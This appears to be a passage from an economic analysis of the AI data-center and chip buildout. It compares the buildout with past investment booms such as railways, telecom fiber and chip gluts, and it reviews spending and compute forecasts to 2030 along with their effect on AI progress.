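Outsiders can check many of these projects without relying on the companies. Satellite images show when builders clear land, put up walls and install cooling equipment, and permits often list buildings and generators. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a site's cooling equipment indicates how much power it can support. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* combines these sources to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The method also works where companies disclose little, as with a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI estimates has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

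The largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years. Despite the bottlenecks, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. Computing capacity at the largest sites has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

Satellite images can't show whether a finished building is full of chips or whether the chips are working, and the database leaves out more than half of the world's AI compute. Construction is still a useful early sign if observers track new projects as well as openings. If companies stopped starting large data centers today, new ones would continue to open until late 2028.

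Trackers that rely on announcements are less reliable. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) appears to undercount running chips. It listed about 100,000 Grace-Blackwell chips in operation in July 2026, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million announced, so by its count only 5% were running. Nvidia, however, had shipped around 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, and the index still listed 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 as being installed, although Epoch AI estimates that they were running at the end of 2025. The index is therefore more useful as a warning about announcements than as a measure of delays.

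### Memory, packaging and chip factories

An AI chip can't ship until a factory has made the processor, memory makers have supplied high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant has joined the two. HBM is made of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging places these stacks beside the processor on a densely wired base, which lets data move between them quickly. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips, even if the other steps have spare capacity.

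Memory shortages became a serious constraint on supply in early 2026, partly because they made servers too expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of server memory were heading toward four and five times their level a year before. Server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators slowed or abandoned projects because they no longer expected to earn enough.

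IntuitionLabs attributes much of the rise in H100 and H200 rents to the cost of HBM. The effect can only be indirect, because the memory in chips already running was paid for years ago. Expensive memory raises the price of new servers, so customers will pay more to rent old ones. Renters also pay a premium for memory. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, and in early September it rented for 39% more.

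SemiAnalysis also reported tight supply of N3, the process TSMC uses to make many of the most advanced processors. Chip factories take years to build and equip, so ordering more capacity can't quickly relieve a shortage. Packaging lines are usually quicker to expand, though they too need specialized equipment.

Estimates of finished chips reflect all three limits together. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that the industry shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and would ship 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Growth in shipments would slow from 61% in 2026 to 43% in 2027. For the compute added each year to grow 2.5 times in 2027, the average chip would have to be about 1.75 times as powerful as in 2026. Chips in leading supercomputers have historically become about 1.6 times as powerful each year, which would give growth of 2.3 times. On these figures, component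 supply would slow growth only slightly in 2027.

### What suppliers' investments suggest

A chip factory or turbine plant has to sell its output for many years to repay its cost, so suppliers that build new ones are betting that demand will outlast current orders. JPMorgan's estimates imply that chip, memory and packaging companies are expanding quickly enough to support millions more chips in 2027. That is evidence that these companies don't expect demand to collapse within a year. It is only weak evidence about demand in 2030, because suppliers can fill many of next year's orders by using existing factories more fully or switching them from other products.

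The jump in memory prices suggests that memory makers either underestimated AI demand or didn't trust it enough to build for it. Their caution prolongs the shortage but would leave a smaller surplus if demand fell.

Companies that own or rent out chips are also protecting themselves. SemiAnalysis found that they used the shortage to demand longer contracts and larger advance payments, so customers would bear more of the loss if rents fell. Amazon has sought to sell about $8 billion of Grace Blackwell chips to a separate company and lease them back, according to a Financial Times report cited by Wallstreetcn. Amazon would not own a share of that company. It expects to need the compute, but it may be less willing to bet on the chips' future value.

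### Politics after the 2026 elections

Political opposition could slow construction even if demand and money remain plentiful. Reuters reported it as one of investors' worries after the Democrats won the US midterm elections in November 2026. A national limit would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress to override a veto, so restrictions from states and local governments are more likely in the next two years.

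Cities and counties usually decide whether a developer can use a piece of land, while state regulators influence how quickly utilities connect a data center and who pays for new power lines. When one county refuses a project, the developer often moves it elsewhere and loses months. Restrictions in several large states at once would be much harder to avoid, especially for companies that have already reserved power there. A developer with one enormous campus has little protection against such restrictions, while Amazon has some because its projects are spread across 16 states.

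Rental prices could help show whether a slowdown in GPU stock growth came from restrictions or weak demand. If governments blocked new data centers while customers still wanted more compute, stocks would grow more slowly but rents for chips already running would rise. If stock growth and rents fell together for several quarters, weak demand would be the more likely cause.

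## Earlier investment booms and chip gluts

Rents, contracts and construction are evidence from an AI boom that is still under way. Earlier booms that have ended can show how long rapid buying lasted, what stopped it, and whether people kept using the equipment afterward.

### British railways

British railway investment roughly doubled each year from 1844 to 1847, rising from £5.0 million to £43.9 million, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a history of the boom by a mathematician who studies investment manias. It peaked at 7.3% of national output. By 1852 it had fallen 78%, to £9.7 million.

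Almost all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. A few early lines had earned 10% a year when government debt paid about 3%, and investors expected the new lines to do as well. But the railways as a group could not match that return. In 1850 they took in £12.7 million, or 5.2% of the £245.8 million invested in them, before paying for coal, wages or repairs. Odlyzko argues that trustworthy figures had already shown there would be too little traffic, but that investors ignored them until the lines opened.

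Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so authorizations are an early record of their plans. Parliament authorized 4,538 miles of line in 1846, 1,354 in 1847 and only 8 in 1850. Speculative excitement peaked in late 1845, authorizations in 1846 and spending in 1847. Spending was still £13.1 million in 1850, as much as in 1845, because companies would rather finish a half-built line and earn a little than abandon it. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how many chips will be delivered in 2027, since companies have already ordered many of them.

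A smaller railway boom in the 1830s turned out better for investors. Railway investment rose tenfold in five years, to £11.0 million in 1839, or 2% of output. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes this boom as wildly speculative but profitable, because projects that had looked like failures succeeded a few years later. Investment still fell 56% between 1839 and 1843, which counts as a burst under this report's definitions even though the railways were worth building.

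### Fiber networks and a growth rate that had expired

Listed US telecom companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or about 21% a year. Spending peaked at about 1.2% of US output. Investment then fell by half, telecom equipment makers collapsed, and the industry stabilized only in 2004, according to Noam (2006). Worldwide, telecom companies had built up over $1 trillion in debt, and their shares lost $4 trillion in value.

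*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) attributes the crash to investors' discovery that transmission capacity greatly exceeded traffic. Many companies had planned for internet traffic to double every three or four months. Traffic did grow that fast for a short time. Estimates from the network equipment maker Cisco, reported in *Internet traffic*, show roughly tenfold growth in both 1995 and 1996. Traffic then grew only two- to threefold a year through 2002, but companies kept building for the earlier rate.

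They also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network, which mostly carried phone calls and private business data. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* gives each type of traffic's share of US long-distance bandwidth and its growth rate at the end of 1997. The last column extends those rates for four years.

| Type of traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Bandwidth after four years (1997 total = 100) |
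|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and business data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Whole network | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand therefore grew about fourfold by the end of 2001, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of actual growth. If the whole network had doubled every three months, demand would have grown more than 65,000-fold.

Over the same four years, companies laid enough cable to increase the total length of fiber fivefold. Equipment makers also learned to send many more colors of light through each fiber, which raised its capacity about 100-fold. Together, these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond reported that a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. The price fell by two-thirds each year, more than twice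 as fast as H100 rents fell in 2024 and 2025.

The 100-fold improvement has only a partial parallel in AI. Telecom companies could upgrade old fiber by replacing the equipment at its ends, but AI companies can't make an old chip as fast as a new one. Better algorithms can still reduce the need for new chips, as better equipment reduced the need for new fiber.

### Chip gluts in 2018 and 2022

Nvidia has been through two gluts in the graphics chips it sells for games. The same chips can mine cryptocurrency by doing calculations that verify transactions in return for new coins. Nvidia's gaming revenue grew 36% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2018. The SEC (2022), the US securities regulator, found that mining had been a significant part of the growth for two quarters in a row and that Nvidia had failed to tell investors. Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle the case, according to Dechert's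 *SEC Tags Nvidia for Alleged Disclosure Insufficiencies in its Cryptocurrency Mining Business* (2022).

Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, mining became less profitable, and sellers had too many graphics cards in stock. Nvidia's quarterly gaming revenue fell 46%, from $1.76 billion in the quarter ending October 2018 to $954 million in the quarter ending January 2019. It did not pass its earlier peak until late 2020.

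The second glut followed a larger boom. Gaming revenue grew 61% in fiscal year 2022, as people spent more time at home and coin prices rose again. Quarterly revenue then fell 57% in six months, from $3.62 billion to $1.57 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2022. Demand for games had weakened, and in September Ethereum, the main cryptocurrency that people mined with graphics chips, switched to a system without mining. Gaming revenue didn't pass its old peak until 2025.

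Both gluts show why a seller's revenue is poor evidence of lasting demand unless outsiders know who is buying and why. In each case the chips worked as well as before, but one group of buyers lost its reason to want more. The comparable risk in AI is that a group of startups runs out of funding. Nvidia as a whole recovered quickly from the 2022 glut because AI companies began buying its data center chips, which it could hardly have planned on. Its total revenue more than doubled in the following fiscal year.

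The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 affected far more companies. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Many buyers responded by ordering more than they needed. World chip sales rose 26% in 2021 and 3% in 2022, when they reached about $574 billion, or roughly 0.6% of world output. Deliveries then caught up while demand for computers and phones weakened, so customers used up their stocks instead of ordering more. Sales fell 8% in 2023.

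The fall in memory chips was much worse than this modest overall decline. Revenue at Micron, one of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, halved in its fiscal year 2023, and the company cut capital spending by about 40%. This history may help explain why memory makers were slow to expand for AI. Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from double ordering, because suppliers could not tell it from real demand.

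### Decades of growth in transistors

Transistors, the switches that make up chips, are the best counterexample. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, estimated in 2003 that the number shipped each year had grown about a billionfold since 1968. It therefore grew about 1.8 times a year for 34 years, close to the rates in AI today.

Spending on chips grew far more slowly, because the price of a transistor fell about ten-millionfold over the period. Buyers could buy vastly more transistors without using up their budgets. Growth in AI compute has depended much more on spending, which has risen faster than compute per dollar.

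The long rise in transistors also included severe busts. World chip sales fell 32% in 2001, from $204 billion to $139 billion. They then recovered, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the bust that the expansion had ended.

Slower expansions can last for decades too. From Poverty to Progress' *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI* reports that US railroad stocks and bonds rose from $1.8 billion in 1860 to $10.6 billion in 1897. That is only about 5% a year, and it measures securities issued rather than equipment built, so it is weak evidence that very fast growth can last.

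### AI on the same measures

Comparing AI with these booms requires an estimate of AI investment as a share of national output. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts projected 2026 capital spending at Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at more than $800 billion. That is about 2.5% of US output, but the total includes data centers abroad and spending unrelated to AI, and it leaves out smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI uses a narrower method that adds up US investment in data center construction, networking equipment and the part of computer spending that exceeds its earlier trend.

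| Boom | Growth before the peak | Share of output at the peak | Fall afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railway investment, 1844–1847 | 2.1 times a year | 7.3% (UK) | 78% in five years |
| US telecom investment, 1995–2000 | 1.2 times a year | About 1.2% (US) | About half |
| Nvidia gaming sales to 2018 | 1.4 times in fiscal 2018 | Very small | 46% in one quarter |
| Nvidia gaming sales to 2022 | 1.6 times in fiscal 2022 | Very small | 57% in two quarters |
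| World chip sales, 2020–2022 | 1.1 times a year | About 0.6% (world) | 8% in one year |
| AI and other hyperscaler investment, 2023–2026 | 1.7 times a year | About 2.5% so far (US) | None yet |

In money terms, AI investment has grown more slowly than British railway investment did, but much faster than US telecom investment. As a share of output, it is already about twice as large as telecom investment was and about a third of the British railway peak.

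Van Nieuwerburgh expects the AI buildout to become much larger, with US investment averaging 3.63% of output from 2025 to 2032, more than in the major US canal, railroad, electrification, highway and telecom booms. Columbia Business School reported his earlier estimate of 2.8%. His projection assumes that companies complete 183 GW of data centers by 2032 and spend $10.3 trillion in total, or about $1.3 trillion a year. The hyperscalers' worldwide spending in 2026 is well below that average, so the 3.63% shows how large the boom would be if construction continued as he projects, not whether it will.

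### Why AI might be different

Those who expect AI to avoid a bust point first to how heavily customers use the chips. Telecom companies were using less than 3% of their fiber in 2002, whereas cloud companies in 2026 describe their AI chips as nearly sold out. This comparison exaggerates the difference because digging the trench is the expensive part of laying fiber, so telecom companies deliberately installed many spare strands at once. Leaving AI chips idle is an expensive mistake. But telecom companies also had too little paying traffic, a problem AI companies have not had so far.

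In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. Revenue would have to grow 64% a year to also cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years. After two years, revenue would be 2.7 times today's, which implies that the yearly cost would be almost four times today's.

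Revenue could grow at the required 64% a year. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google recently grew 56%, a little less than required, but that includes much ordinary cloud business that grows more slowly. Combined sales at OpenAI and Anthropic have grown far faster than 64% a year, though OpenAI's recent stall shows how quickly growth could slow. The present surplus gives companies some room for error, but it doesn't pay for data centers that open in 2028.

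The hyperscalers also have more money than most telecom companies did, but this advantage has shrunk as their capital spending has overtaken their operating cash flow. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) had already expected firms to borrow more, including from private credit funds. Borrowers have less time to wait for demand to recover, though rising debt doesn't make a bust inevitable.

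Another worry is that AI equipment won't last. Kedrosky (2026), in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, notes that earlier infrastructure booms often left useful assets even after investors lost heavily. Trains can use a railway line for a century, but much of the computing equipment in an AI campus may be obsolete within several years. That equipment makes up about two-thirds of the campus's cost by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. The buildings, grid connections and cooling systems should last longer.

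Fiber had a similar problem, despite its long physical life. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) gives his impression that companies never used much of the fiber they laid around 2000 because better fiber replaced it. In some cases, they threaded the new fiber through empty pipes left over from the boom. By analogy, companies might keep today's data centers but fill them with newer chips.

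Short-lived equipment has one advantage in a glut, which is that it disappears sooner. Faster growth in demand helps too. If demand grows at a steady rate, and nobody adds or retires capacity, the time needed to absorb a glut is:

years = log(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log(yearly growth of demand)

If AI companies had twice the compute they needed and demand doubled every year, they would need all of it after one year. US long-distance networks had about 125 times as much potential capacity per unit of demand in 2001 as in 1997. Even if demand had doubled every year, it would have taken about seven years to return to the 1997 ratio. The recovery times differ because the second excess was much larger, and nobody knows how large an AI glut would be.

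AI also has unusually few large buyers. Van Nieuwerburgh lists dependence on a small number of tenants among the main risks to investors. A data center built for one lab depends on that lab for its revenue, whereas a railway served many travelers and merchants. But a few well-informed buyers could notice a glut and coordinate deliveries with suppliers sooner than thousands of railway shareholders could.

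### When investment falls but use keeps rising

A financial bust, a fall in investment and a fall in use are separate events. British railway investment fell 78% between 1847 and 1852, but the length of railway in service rose 86% and revenue rose 79%, as lines ordered during the boom opened. Shareholders still did badly, because revenue per mile fell and many had paid far too much for their shares.

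The telecom crash had the same pattern. Cisco estimated that global internet traffic was almost five times its 2000 level by 2002 and nearly 18 times by 2004. *Internet Traffic Growth* gives a lower rate, close to doubling each year since 1997, but also finds that growth continued after the crash. According to Odlyzko, revenue from telecom services kept rising too. The crash hit equipment suppliers hardest because their sales depended on how much capacity customers added, not how much they used.

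Chip makers are in the same position. If people used twice as much AI next year but better software let each chip do twice the work, labs could meet the demand without more chips. Even without better software, labs could meet growing demand with chips they had bought too early. Rising use of AI is therefore good evidence that the technology is valuable, but weaker evidence that chip purchases will keep growing.

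Investment can also return after a long gap. Odlyzko finds that British railway investment in the 1860s boom was about as large in real terms as in the 1840s, though smaller relative to the economy. Someone who predicted in 1847 that Britain would build many more railways would have been right, but an engineering firm that expanded to build them could have gone bankrupt long before demand returned.

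### Why history doesn't give a reliable probability

The railway, telecom, gaming and double-ordering cases all ended in a fall, but people remember them largely for that reason, so they don't show how often booms end that way. Even four booms picked at random would be thin evidence. If only half of all booms ended in a bust, four out of four would still do so one time in 16. These cases also aren't fully independent, since Nvidia's second glut and the wider chip glut both happened after the pandemic.

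Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found some 200 booms that required a physical buildout. About three in four ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and US nuclear power in the 1970s. If the 200 cases were independent, sampling error would be only about 6 percentage points either way.

But we can't tell from the size of the sample whether AI resembles bicycles, nuclear power or transistors. A different definition of a boom or a bust could change the result. Transistors, for example, could count as one long success or as several busts, depending on where a researcher divides the record. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak, but that doesn't measure how far purchases of equipment fell.

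Knowing that three in four booms end in a bust also isn't enough to predict when a bust will come. If the busts were spread evenly over the ten years after a boom begins, the chance of a bust in any two-year period, judged from the start of the boom, would be only 15%. Someone deciding whether to build a chip factory needs to know the timing too, and the length of past booms varied widely. British railway investment peaked after three years of rapid growth, while transistor shipments were still growing after three decades.

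## Forecasts of AI spending and compute to 2030

Most investment banks and market researchers that forecast AI spending expect it to rise steeply in 2027. Those that forecast as far as 2028 expect growth to slow sharply or stop, and one expects spending to fall modestly.

### A steep rise, then a plateau

The forecasts below date from July to December 2026. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) summarizes TrendForce's forecast, and Masoni's *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (2026) gives UBS's. TrendForce is a market research firm. 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026) and 环球网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026) report several others from notes to clients.

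| Forecaster | Whose spending | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's Asia team, September | Seven US companies, including CoreWeave and SpaceX | $933 billion | $1.58 trillion (+69%) | – |
| TrendForce, October | Five US and four Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion (+60%) | – |
| JPMorgan's credit strategists, November | All AI-related spending | – | $1.4 trillion (almost double) | Almost flat from quarter to quarter by early 2028 |
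| Goldman Sachs, reported in November | Hyperscalers | – | $1.2 trillion (+50%) | – |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | – | About +40% | High single digits |
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | $673 billion | +25% | +6% |
| Entext, reported in November | Hyperscalers | – | About +25% | – |
| Morgan Stanley, reported in November | Cloud companies | – | – | +12% |
| Capital Economics, November | Hyperscalers | About $800 billion | Slower growth than in 2026 | About −10% |

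The dollar totals differ partly because they cover different companies, so the growth rates are easier to compare. Forecast growth ranges from about 25% to almost 100% for 2027, but only from −10% to 12% for 2028.

The credit strategists' longer forecast also implies that spending will plateau. They expect companies to build 151 GW of data centers between 2027 and 2031 for $7 trillion, which averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as their figure for 2027. If both figures cover the same kinds of spending, the forecast allows no lasting growth after 2027. Most projects take years and need money in advance, so much of what companies raise in 2027 will pay for construction in 2028.

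The forecasts for 2027 have firmer support because many of the orders already exist. Dell booked $60.9 billion of AI server orders in the quarter that ended in July 2026 and delivered $16.4 billion. Some customers may have ordered more than they need, however. JPMorgan's Asia team also expects the chips to pay for themselves. According to Wallstreetcn, the team estimates that a model developer could earn $20 billion to $40 billion a year from each gigawatt, up from about $10 billion in 2025. If Anthropic had about 4 GW in the third quarter of 2026, it was earning around $17 billion a year per gigawatt, a little below that range.

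Capital Economics doubts that AI revenue can keep up with planned spending. Its chief economic adviser, Vicky Redwood, calculates that revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify that spending (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). That is about 78% a year for four years. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown much faster than that, but from a small base, and Redwood thinks a tenfold rise would require AI to displace existing businesses and workers far more quickly than it has so far.

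Redwood still doesn't expect a collapse, because companies will have to replace old equipment and fear losing a market in which the winner takes most of the business. But the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June 2026 that disappointing returns could make lenders pull back suddenly and turn the boom into a long bust.

Bloomberg Intelligence has since cut its forecast of neocloud spending for 2027 to 2030 to $754.8 billion, down from $1.27 trillion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It also lowered its forecasts by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon. 何映辰 (2026), in *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成*, attributes the cuts to difficulties with construction, permits and financing, and partly to tighter policy on data centers after the midterm elections. The neocloud cut averages about $130 billion a year, less than a tenth of what TrendForce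 expects the nine companies in its forecast to spend in 2027, so it would hurt CoreWeave and its rivals far more than it would reduce chip purchases worldwide.

### From dollars to compute

The next table converts three of the spending forecasts into compute. The assumptions are that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, that companies retire no chips, and that spending on chips grows as fast as total capital spending. Each row starts with a stock of 100 units, of which companies added 60 in the past year. That is the share they would have added if additions had been growing 2.5 times a year.

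| Forecast | Growth in spending | New compute | Compared with the previous year's 60 | Stock at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce for 2027 | +60% | 125 | 2.08 times | 225 |
| UBS for 2028 | +6% | 83 | 1.38 times | 183 |
| Capital Economics for 2028 | −10% | 70 | 1.17 times | 170 |

In the last row, companies spend 10% less but still buy 17% more compute, and the stock grows by 70%. All three cases count as slowing growth, and the 10% fall in spending would not be a burst in compute. Sustained growth would need spending on chips to rise about 92% a year.

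Even a much deeper fall in spending might only slightly reduce the compute added each year. British railway investment fell 78% in five years, or about 26% a year on average. If spending on AI chips fell at that rate for five years, chip makers would lose most of their revenue. But if price-performance kept improving 1.3 times a year, yearly additions of compute would shrink by only about 4% a year.

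Spending on chips may grow faster than total capital spending. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise 92%, from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, which is the increase that sustained growth in compute would need. But it expects shipments to rise only 36%, so the average server would cost about 41% more. For a dollar to buy 1.3 times as much compute as in 2026, the average server would have to be about 1.84 times as powerful. If it were only 1.6 times as powerful, matching the historical pace for chips in leading supercomputers, compute per dollar would improve by just 13%. At that rate, if spending fell 10%, the amount of compute added would be almost the same as the year before.

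Memory is one reason for the higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that the price of server memory will rise about 270% in 2026. It forecasts that memory's share of capital spending at major cloud companies will rise from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. If total spending grew 50% in 2027, as TrendForce then expected, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9%.

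The 68% share for memory is hard to reconcile with other forecasts. TrendForce forecast that nine cloud companies would spend roughly $1.3 trillion in 2027, and 68% of that is almost $900 billion. Gartner (2026) expected memory revenue from all customers worldwide to pass $1 trillion that year. Unless the total is far above $1 trillion, these nine companies would be buying most of the world's memory by value. The 68% is therefore probably too high, though memory clearly accounts for a good part of the growth in budgets.

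Companies could save money by putting less memory in each server, as TrendForce suggests. The H100e count would not reflect this change, but the servers would handle long agentic tasks less well.

Spending could also fall in 2028 because memory gets cheaper, even if companies buy as many chips as before. If memory made up half of capital spending and its price dropped by a fifth, companies could buy the same equipment for 10% less, which would match the fall Capital Economics expects.

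### Forecasts that kept rising

Analysts have repeatedly underestimated AI spending. Goldman Sachs noted in late 2025 that forecasts at the start of 2024 and 2025 had implied growth of about 20% each year. Hyperscalers' capital spending grew 56% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, according to Vanguard.

The forecasts for 2026 have followed the same pattern. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) predicted growth of 24%, and TrendForce raised its figure at least five times over the following year.

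| Date of forecast | Companies | Spending in 2026 | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | Over $520 billion | 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | Over $600 billion | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | Over $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | About $830 billion | 79% |
| August 2026 | 9 | Over $887 billion | About 91% (calculated) |
| October 2026 | 9 | $957 billion | 106% |

Part of the increase came from adding ByteDance, which is absent from TrendForce's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) but appears in the May forecast. This addition largely does not affect the forecast growth rates, which rose from 24% to 106%. For the same starting level, the latest estimate is about two-thirds higher than the first.

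Other forecasts were also too low. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026) reports that the consensus forecast for hyperscaler spending in 2026 rose from below $500 billion at the start of the year to $791 billion by August, although the two figures may cover different groups of companies. UBS's July estimate of $673 billion is already below the $720 billion to $740 billion that the four largest spenders now plan to spend.

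Analysts mostly follow the companies' own plans, which helps explain why their forecasts err in the same direction. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) raised its forecast as the large US companies reported earnings, and TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) raised it again after several of them increased their budgets. A company that expects to spend more next quarter may not say so until it has signed the contracts. Forecasts based on company plans therefore tend to be too low in a boom and may be too high when companies start canceling them.

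Higher prices also explain part of the error. In the May forecast, TrendForce linked roughly $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion in spending to more expensive components. In April, Gartner predicted that global chip revenue would exceed $1.3 trillion in 2026 (Gartner, 2026), and in August it raised the forecast to $1.6 trillion. Memory prices were also rising steeply, so analysts underestimated compute purchases by less than they underestimated spending.

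If forecasts for 2028 were as far below the outcome as TrendForce's first forecast for 2026, UBS's forecast of 6% growth would have to be raised to about 76%. One reason not to make that correction is that the earlier errors came while hyperscalers could still pay for their data centers from operating cash flow. Another is that bond investors have become less eager to lend to them. Masoni reports that orders for the companies' bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February 2026 to less than twice in July.

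Some purchases in 2026 may also have been made earlier than they otherwise would have been. Dell'Oro, another market research firm, thought buyers might have ordered early to avoid price increases, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). The record covers only years of rapid growth, so it can't show how quickly these analysts would notice a downturn.

Forecasts for different parts of the supply chain can also conflict. In July, the investment research firm Empirical Research pointed out that analysts expected more revenue growth at AI suppliers than the hyperscalers' slowing budgets could support. To meet those expectations, suppliers needed either another rise in those budgets or other customers. Budget forecasts rose over the next three months, and TrendForce increased its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%. But Bloomberg Intelligence now expects much lower spending by neoclouds,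 which were among the other customers that might have filled the gap.

### Forecasts of compute itself

Two research forecasts started from physical limits instead of company budgets. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined electricity, chip production, training data and the delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. The study did not predict that a company would pay for such a run, which would require an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

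The physical side of that forecast still looks reasonable. Epoch AI expected single data center campuses of 1 to 5 GW to be possible by 2030, and New Carlisle already had about 1.1 GW in 2026. Reaching 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2030 would take about 400 times the compute used for Grok 4 in July 2025, which means growing about threefold a year. That is well below the fivefold trend but faster than the world's stock of AI compute would grow if spending leveled off.

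*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives more detailed predictions, made for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. The estimates of chip production don't depend on that scenario. Dean expected chip efficiency to improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and production to grow by a factor of 1.65. Together, these give growth of about 2.25 times a year, enough to raise the world's stock from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

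Dean estimated chip production by looking for the slowest step. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory output could both double every year, but newer chips are harder to make, so he divided the growth by 1.2. He thought factories for the processors themselves were very unlikely to limit production before 2028.

| | Dean's forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
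| Growth in yearly additions, 2025 | 2.2 times | 3.1 times |
| Compute of the leading lab, end of 2025 | About 1.25 million H100e (calculated from his growth rate) | 1.74 million at OpenAI |
| Spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion planned by four companies, including some other spending |
| Annualized revenue of the leading lab, end of 2026 | $50 billion | About $50 billion at OpenAI and more at Anthropic |

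This is a good result for a forecast from April 2025. Dean's total for 2025 was close partly because he started with too large a stock and expected it to grow too slowly, and these errors offset each other. His account of the bottlenecks was less accurate, because SemiAnalysis was already reporting a shortage of advanced processor manufacturing in early 2026.

The forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 could now come true even if growth slows. Companies added roughly 13 million H100e in 2025. If additions grow 2.5 times in 2026, sales since the start of the boom will total about 53 million. Reaching 100 million would then take another 47 million in 2027, which is 1.4 times the additions of 2026. These are chips sold, and many would not be running until 2028.

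Dean also expected growth to slow after 2027. Once AI chips use a large part of the world's advanced factories, production can grow only as fast as companies build new ones. He estimated that factory capacity would grow about 1.25 times a year. With better chips, the compute added each year would then grow about 1.7 times a year. UBS's forecast of 6% growth in spending implies 1.4 times at the usual price-performance. On these forecasts, limits on both factory capacity and company budgets would slow growth in 2028.

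### What slower growth would do to AI progress

A lab whose compute grows fivefold a year has ten times as much after 17 months. If its compute grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, as the world's stock would in the Capital Economics case, the same increase takes more than four years. Longer training runs could delay the effect of this slower growth on the largest models, but only for a while.

Better algorithms could make up for some of the lost growth in compute if labs keep finding them. But Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that algorithmic progress would slow too, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. They study an AI model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In their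 model, this means growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. If a lab's compute went from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, the horizon would take twice as long to double.

If the growth of OpenAI's compute slows as projected, the model implies that AI would reach tasks that take a person a month, at 80% reliability, about seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. That delay depends heavily on the projection, and labs' compute plans have changed a great deal since 2025. The evidence for the model is also limited, because compute and algorithms improved together throughout the period, which makes their separate effects hard to measure.

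The model also rules out a case that many AI researchers consider important, in which AI systems improve algorithms enough to speed up progress without more chips. Dean's scenario relies on something close to this. By the end of 2027 in that scenario, the leading lab uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

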